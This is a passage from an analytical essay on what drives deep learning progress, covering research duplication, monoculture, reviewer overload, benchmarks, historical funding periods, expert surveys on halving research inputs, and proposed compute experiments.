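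On two of the three measures, topic diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. The third, which ignores how many papers each topic has, mostly leveled off earlier. The field kept growing so fast that 60% of the AI papers in the data appeared after 2018. So more and more papers covered a range of topics that was no longer getting wider. This makes duplication more likely, but a single topic can contain many different ideas, so the study can't show how much there was.

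Companies studied a narrower range of topics than other institutions, even in samples with the same number of papers. They concentrated on deep learning and its uses in language, vision and online recommendations. Google, Microsoft, MIT and Stanford had some of the narrowest ranges, although the estimates for single organizations are very uncertain. Large technology firms and elite universities also gained the most from the deep learning boom, which means much of the growth went to places that already worked on similar topics.

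Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, found a related pattern in AI researchers' methods. Publications on neural networks began to rise sharply in 2013, while the number on rival methods, such as support vector machines, stayed roughly constant. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, a farming term for growing a single crop.

A monoculture can be very productive for a time, because researchers who use the same methods can easily build on each other's results. It becomes a problem if the shared approach stops improving and few people have developed an alternative. Before 2012, neural networks were one such alternative, and a small group had kept working on them through years of low interest. A narrower field also has fewer ideas to combine. Klinger and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which combined deep learning with an older method of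 searching through possible moves.

### More to learn

As results accumulate, newcomers may need to study longer before they can add anything, or specialize and work in larger teams. AI papers do have more authors and longer reference lists than in the 1980s, but changes in custom may be part of the reason. Students under pressure to publish more may share the work, and authors may cite more because journals and reviewers expect it.

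Deep learning also made some older knowledge unnecessary. Networks learn from examples much of what experts in vision or linguistics once had to program by hand, and free toolkits do the calculus. The amount a newcomer had to learn may therefore have fallen at first, even as the number of papers rose.

If growing knowledge were steadily making researchers less productive, we would expect inventions per research dollar to fall in the wider economy too. The magazine Asterisk reports that Teresa Fort and colleagues found no such fall among US firms in a 2025 study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was about 50% higher than in 1977, although the data varied so much that there may have been no real increase. The number of patents per dollar that later inventions built on had roughly tripled. Asterisk concludes that the problem is turning inventions into sales. That can't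 explain lower research productivity on deep learning benchmarks, because a method can set a record without being sold.

### Overloaded reviewers

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions more than doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated nearly 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026).

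The limit has had little visible effect so far. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

This surge in submissions is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author and attributes it partly to AI tools that make research faster and easier. The surge also came long after most of the field's growth.

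Conferences review papers in more depth, but a growing field also has more reviewers. In 2026, ICLR had only about 8% more submissions than reviewers. If each paper gets four reviews, the average reviewer writes about 4.3. This load stays constant if papers and reviewers grow at the same rate, and it rises when each researcher submits more papers.

Fast growth makes reviewers less experienced. If the number of researchers doubles in two years, at least half of them have been in the field for less than two years. A conference can exclude beginners from reviewing, but then the remaining reviewers have more papers to review. Overworked or inexperienced reviewers probably reject more good papers. These mistakes delay progress less in deep learning than in many other fields, because most authors at the main conferences also post their papers on arXiv, where anyone can read them.

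### Shared tools and benchmarks

Growth can also make each researcher more productive. A dataset or software tool takes about as much work to create whether 100 or 10,000 people use it, so the same work helps more researchers in a larger field. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online for anyone to download. This collection, the UCI repository, helped make shared test data a standard part of machine learning. Companies later contributed a great deal as well. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers were more likely than those from other institutions to deal with code and the code-sharing site GitHub, which suggests that companies release more software for others to use.

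Benchmarks helped the field take in new people quickly. Koch and Peterson trace them to 1985, when the US defense research agency DARPA had only a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to know what its money was buying. Its program manager Allen Sears proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings their programs had not processed before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model of the kind some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. It won by a wide margin the following year.

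After that, researchers could settle many disagreements by comparing scores. A newcomer could prove that a method was better without first winning over the field's leading figures, and others could adopt it before peer review had finished. Koch and Peterson argue that this let AI research grow and advance faster than before. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson suggests that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, deep learning might have taken many more years to win acceptance.

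According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarks also made research more uniform. When publication depends on a record score, the safest choice is to make a slight change to the best existing model. As more researchers do this, they produce many small changes to the same few models. Changes of this kind did poorly when Narang, Zhao and their colleagues re-tested them.

Faster tools do not remove the duplication effect either. In the example with 100 ideas, software that doubles everyone's speed has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, who would still find many of the same ideas. A new dataset or a more powerful chip can do more, because it lets researchers test ideas they could not test before.

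Research productivity on benchmarks fell after 2012 even though researchers benefited from shared tools. Duplication, crowding and ideas becoming harder to find must therefore together have reduced productivity by more than the measured fall.

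## What would have happened with less money and fewer researchers?

Deep learning would probably have progressed more slowly with less money and fewer researchers, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Before 2012, when funding was scarce, a few small groups kept making progress while chips became cheaper. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median estimate of 30% less progress over the previous decade if research effort had been half as large. Most experiments that could give a firmer answer have been proposed but not run.

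### Why the trends fit several answers

Money followed results, and it paid for people, compute and data at the same time. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff grew at a natural-log rate of 0.85 a year and its compute at 1.3, while the algorithmic efficiency of language models grew at 1.1. Suppose that

1.1 = a × 0.85 + b × 1.3 + c,

where a is the effect of extra people, b is the effect of extra compute and c is the progress that would have happened anyway. The equation holds if people did everything (a ≈ 1.3), if compute did everything (b ≈ 0.85) or if neither mattered (c = 1.1). If staff had grown half as fast, efficiency would also have grown half as fast in the first case, and no slower than it did in the other two.

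A longer record doesn't help if everything keeps growing at the same rates, because each year gives the same equation. Using shares of spending as weights determines the relative sizes of a and b, but it still assumes that c is zero. To learn more, we need periods in which money, people and compute did not grow together.

### The perceptron after 1958

In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The Navy's research office paid for the work. A simulation on an IBM 704 computer learned to distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, and the New York Times reported that a first full machine would cost about $100,000. Groups at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute worked on similar systems.

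The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, and researchers knew of no practical way to train more than one. Interest and funding declined during the 1960s. Many accounts blame Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), which proved that simple perceptrons can't recognize some basic patterns, but several groups had turned to other work years earlier.

More money in 1958 could not have produced anything like modern deep learning. The IBM 704 performed at most about 12,000 floating-point additions per second, so the 4.7 × 10^17 operations used to train AlexNet would have taken one machine more than a million years and ten machines more than 100,000.

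The decline in funding may also have delayed the adoption of backpropagation. The method takes very little computing power to invent or to try on a small network. Paul Werbos described it in a doctoral thesis in 1974, when few people worked on neural networks, and it attracted little attention until other researchers popularized it in 1986. If more people had been working in the field, they might have noticed it sooner.

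### The revival after 1986

Backpropagation brought researchers back to neural networks. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, was first held in 1987, and by the early 1990s it was accepting about one and a half times as many papers as in its first year. A large DARPA-sponsored study of neural networks, published in 1988, compared computer simulations with the nervous systems of animals, from worms to humans, by number of connections and speed. It found that hardware was limiting important applications, and DARPA then began a program to fund the field.

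This time the field had more people and a good training method, but still far too little compute. The immediate results were useful but modest, such as networks that read checks for banks. The ideas from these years lasted longer, including the LSTM and LeCun's image-recognition network, which AlexNet later resembled.

Much of the benefit from the researchers of the late 1980s therefore came more than 20 years later, so anyone who compared funding with progress in 1995 would have missed it. If there had been fewer researchers around 1990, the Toronto team might have had the graphics cards in 2012 but no suitable design to train on them.

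### Cheap chips in the lean 2000s

In the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods to neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a program on neural computation. Geoffrey Hinton led it, and its members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. On a small budget, the program helped scattered researchers meet and work together. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which revived some interest in them.

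Meanwhile, chips kept improving. In 2009 a Stanford team reported that graphics cards could train some large networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. A year later, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland set a record for recognizing handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, a training method more than 20 years old. They used larger networks, many distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards.

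The Swiss group did not depend on CIFAR, and in 2011 it also won a traffic sign recognition contest. Deep learning would therefore probably still have broken through without CIFAR's support, perhaps a few years later. But the Swiss group built on LeCun's earlier networks, so its work does not show that the field could have progressed without the people who kept it going.

AlexNet was trained on only $1,000 worth of graphics cards, but more money might have brought the breakthrough forward. If price-performance improved 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the same computing speed would have cost about $10,000 around 2005 and $100,000 around 2000. The true cost was probably higher, because ordinary processors were less suited to neural networks and Nvidia released CUDA only in 2007. Even so, a well-funded laboratory could have afforded several times these amounts. It would also have had to pay for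 a dataset like ImageNet, and someone would have had to believe the attempt was worthwhile.

These three periods are too few to show that compute matters and money does not. Funding brought modest results after 1958 and 1986, when there wasn't enough compute, and cheap compute later led to AlexNet without much money. But the training methods and the available data also changed between the periods, and AlexNet relied on ideas that earlier funding had supported. The three periods are also a poor guide to the years after 2012, when larger budgets became the main source of growth in training compute. By 2020 a large budget could buy enough computing power, which no realistic budget could have done in 1958.

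### Halving one input at a time

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine learning researchers estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if one factor had been different. Each person answered three of five such questions, chosen at random. The survey team repeated the questions in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the results in a chart without listing the medians.

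| Input | Imagined change (2016 wording) | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Answers, 2016 | Loss compared with other inputs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much | 30% | 71 | Among the smallest |
| Funding | Half as much | 40% | 68 | In between |
| Cost of computing | A 5-fold fall instead of a 20-fold fall | 50% | 64 | Largest |
| Training datasets | Half the effort to enlarge and share them | 40% | 71 | In between |
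| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% | 59 | Among the smallest |

Most surprisingly, algorithms fell from a tie for first place in 2016 to near the bottom in 2023. The 2016 survey covered the decade starting in 2006, before the deep learning boom, while the 2023 survey covered 2013 to 2023, when training runs grew enormously. Researchers who had just seen ChatGPT may also have given more credit to scale. Part of the change could be chance, since the 2016 survey had about 60 to 70 answers per question.

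Grace and colleagues thought the fairly even 2023 results weakened the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, omits this remark and no longer names the inputs that mattered least, but it still ranks computing costs first.

The imagined changes differ in size, so that ranking does not show that hardware matters more than money. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* describes a halving of researchers and funding, a difference of one doubling. It describes computing costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold, which makes computing four times as expensive by the end of the decade, a difference of two doublings. This cost gap opens gradually, but it is widest in the final years, when the largest training runs take place. We would therefore expect the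 computing question to get the larger answer even if doubling funding and doubling price-performance were equally valuable.

The inputs also overlap. The 2016 medians add up to 210%, so they can't be shares of a total. Halving funding would normally mean fewer researchers, less compute and smaller datasets. If halving researcher effort reduces progress by 30% and halving work on datasets reduces it by 40%, then halving both would reduce it by 58%, assuming the effects multiply (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) and before counting any loss of compute. Yet the median estimate for halving funding was only a 40% reduction. Respondents may have expected laboratories to cut waste first, or researchers to accept lower pay. They may also have considered each question on its own.

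Algorithms differ from the other four items because researchers produce better algorithms. Anyone who asks what would have happened with half as much algorithmic progress is assuming an outcome without asking what would have caused it.

### What the 30% answer implies

Halving research effort is a much milder change than removing its growth. If a field grew from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers in a decade, having half as many throughout would still have meant a tenfold rise, from 500 to 5,000.

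In the Jones model, permanently halving effort therefore slows progress fairly little. In the earlier example, efficiency and effort both triple every year, and λ and β are both 0.5. If effort is half as large for ten years, efficiency ends up at about half the level it would have reached, a loss of one doubling out of nearly 16, or 6% of the progress. If effort grows only tenfold over the decade, and β is lower so that efficiency still triples every year, halving effort loses about three doublings, or 19%. Holding effort constant would lose far more, between a third and two-thirds of the doublings in these two examples.

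The median answer of 30% is higher than either figure for halved effort. It fits the model if researchers duplicate some work (λ ≈ 0.5) but ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0). Halving effort would then cut the pace by a factor of 2^0.5, a loss of 29%. But a tenfold rise in effort would also have made progress more than three times as fast, and Besiroglu's benchmarks show no such acceleration.

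One explanation is that respondents did not count progress in doublings. The survey asked about progress "as you naturally conceive of it". Someone who thinks of a model half as efficient as half the achievement could reasonably answer 50%, even though the field would be less than a year behind in the yearly tripling example. Respondents may also have underestimated how much harder ideas become to find. The sample answers in the questions may have influenced them too. Those in the question about researchers were 50% and 20%, and the median response of 30% lies between them.

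### How far to trust the answers

Some respondents probably misread the question. In 2023 Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. Taken literally, an answer of 100% means that half as many researchers, for example, would have made no progress at all, which is hard to defend. Some people who gave that answer may have meant that the field would have made 100% as much progress as it did. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full anonymized responses, so other researchers can test how much the results change without the extreme answers.

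The typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years but had to judge a whole decade. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. People working in industry, who are the most likely to have seen what large budgets can do, were only 61% as common among participants as among non-participants in samples of the two groups. The survey team found no evidence of strong participation bias, but it only checked whether such differences between people were associated with different forecasts about human-level AI, not with different answers to the questions about inputs.

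The wording of a question can greatly change the forecasts in such surveys. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about all occupations, which sounds nearly the same, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

People also misjudge counterfactuals about their own recent work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Estimating how a whole field would have developed over ten years is harder, and nobody can check the answer.

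The survey shows only that the typical respondent in 2016 thought each of the five inputs had made a substantial difference, and the 2023 results are consistent with this. The exact percentages are too uncertain to use for estimating the effect of the surge.

### Sudden changes in tools, staff and chips

A few studies of AI research or nearby fields use events that suddenly changed one input, but none measures the overall pace of deep learning progress.

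The closest parallel to cheap graphics cards is Microsoft's Kinect, a games accessory from 2010 that tracks body movements. Hobbyists soon found a way to connect it to ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap motion sensor. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, found that researchers then produced more ideas and moved into more varied subjects. The effect was stronger among those new to motion sensing, which suggests that cheaper equipment can raise output partly by letting newcomers enter a field. However, the study measured publications, which may not reflect whether the systems themselves improved.

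Universities that lost AI professors to industry provide some evidence about the effect of having fewer researchers. Gofman and Jin found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* that students at these universities founded fewer AI start-ups after the professors left, so losing a teacher can have effects years later. But the professors took their skills to companies, so the study can't show what would have happened if the whole field had been smaller.

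Grant competitions allow another comparison, because applicants just above and just below the cutoff for funding are similar. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared such applicants to the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. A grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere, which they could not have done if every funder had cut its budget at once. The same method could work for AI grants or donated computing time, but it would not show the effect of a cut by every funder either.

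The closest thing to a sudden change in access to chips came in October 2022, when the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It is hard to measure the effect by comparing Chinese laboratories with those elsewhere before and after the change, because Nvidia sold slightly weaker versions to China for another year, companies stockpiled chips, and some could rent computing power abroad. Chinese developers could also learn from foreign research that had used more compute, so if they kept pace, that would show that a follower can manage with fewer chips, but not that the whole field could have.

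### Assigning compute at random

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve algorithms. As in Trammell's proposed experiment, researchers could not get extra resources for good results during the test. A company that already rations chips could do this fairly cheaply. When several teams with similarly promising proposals want more compute than is available, it could draw lots to decide who gets it, and it could assign additional engineers the same way.

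Such a test would need many teams, because a few large improvements account for much of the progress. Suppose that one improvement in fifty is very large, as in Epoch AI's model of benchmark records, and that a company gives extra compute to 20 teams and the usual amount to another 20. If each team finds one improvement and the extra compute has no effect, there is still a 44% chance that exactly one of the two groups will find a very large improvement, which could decide the comparison.

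Teams in the same company also share ideas. If the group with less compute adopts the other group's discoveries, the measured difference between them will be too small. A test with 40 teams would also miss much of the duplication effect, since extra staff can help one team even when the same increase everywhere would mostly produce repeated work. Trammell's proposal to vary the size of groups of AI agents addresses both problems better, because the groups can work separately and each can be as large as the experimenter can afford.

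A small experiment also can't show whether a method works in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing this would require training a model that large. Only a few companies could pay for one such run, let alone one for each group.

It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the compute or twice the staff. Their answers could be used to test the assumption that spending shares measure what each input contributes. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 59%, and doubling staff alone raises it by 26%. If most managers thought extra staff would help more, the weights would be doubtful. However, managers may exaggerate when they hope for a larger budget, and their guesses may be no better than those of METR's participants. Researchers could check the guesses by asking before a planned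 expansion and comparing the answers with what happened.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies publish some of the missing data, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each laboratory and how research spending is divided among people, data, experimental compute and running AI systems that help with research. They also want direct measures of how much AI models contribute, such as the share of technical advances that the models produce. These figures would make the existing estimates more accurate. They could also help separate the effects of people and compute if companies changed the mix of the two for outside reasons, such as a delayed data center or a sudden chip shortage.
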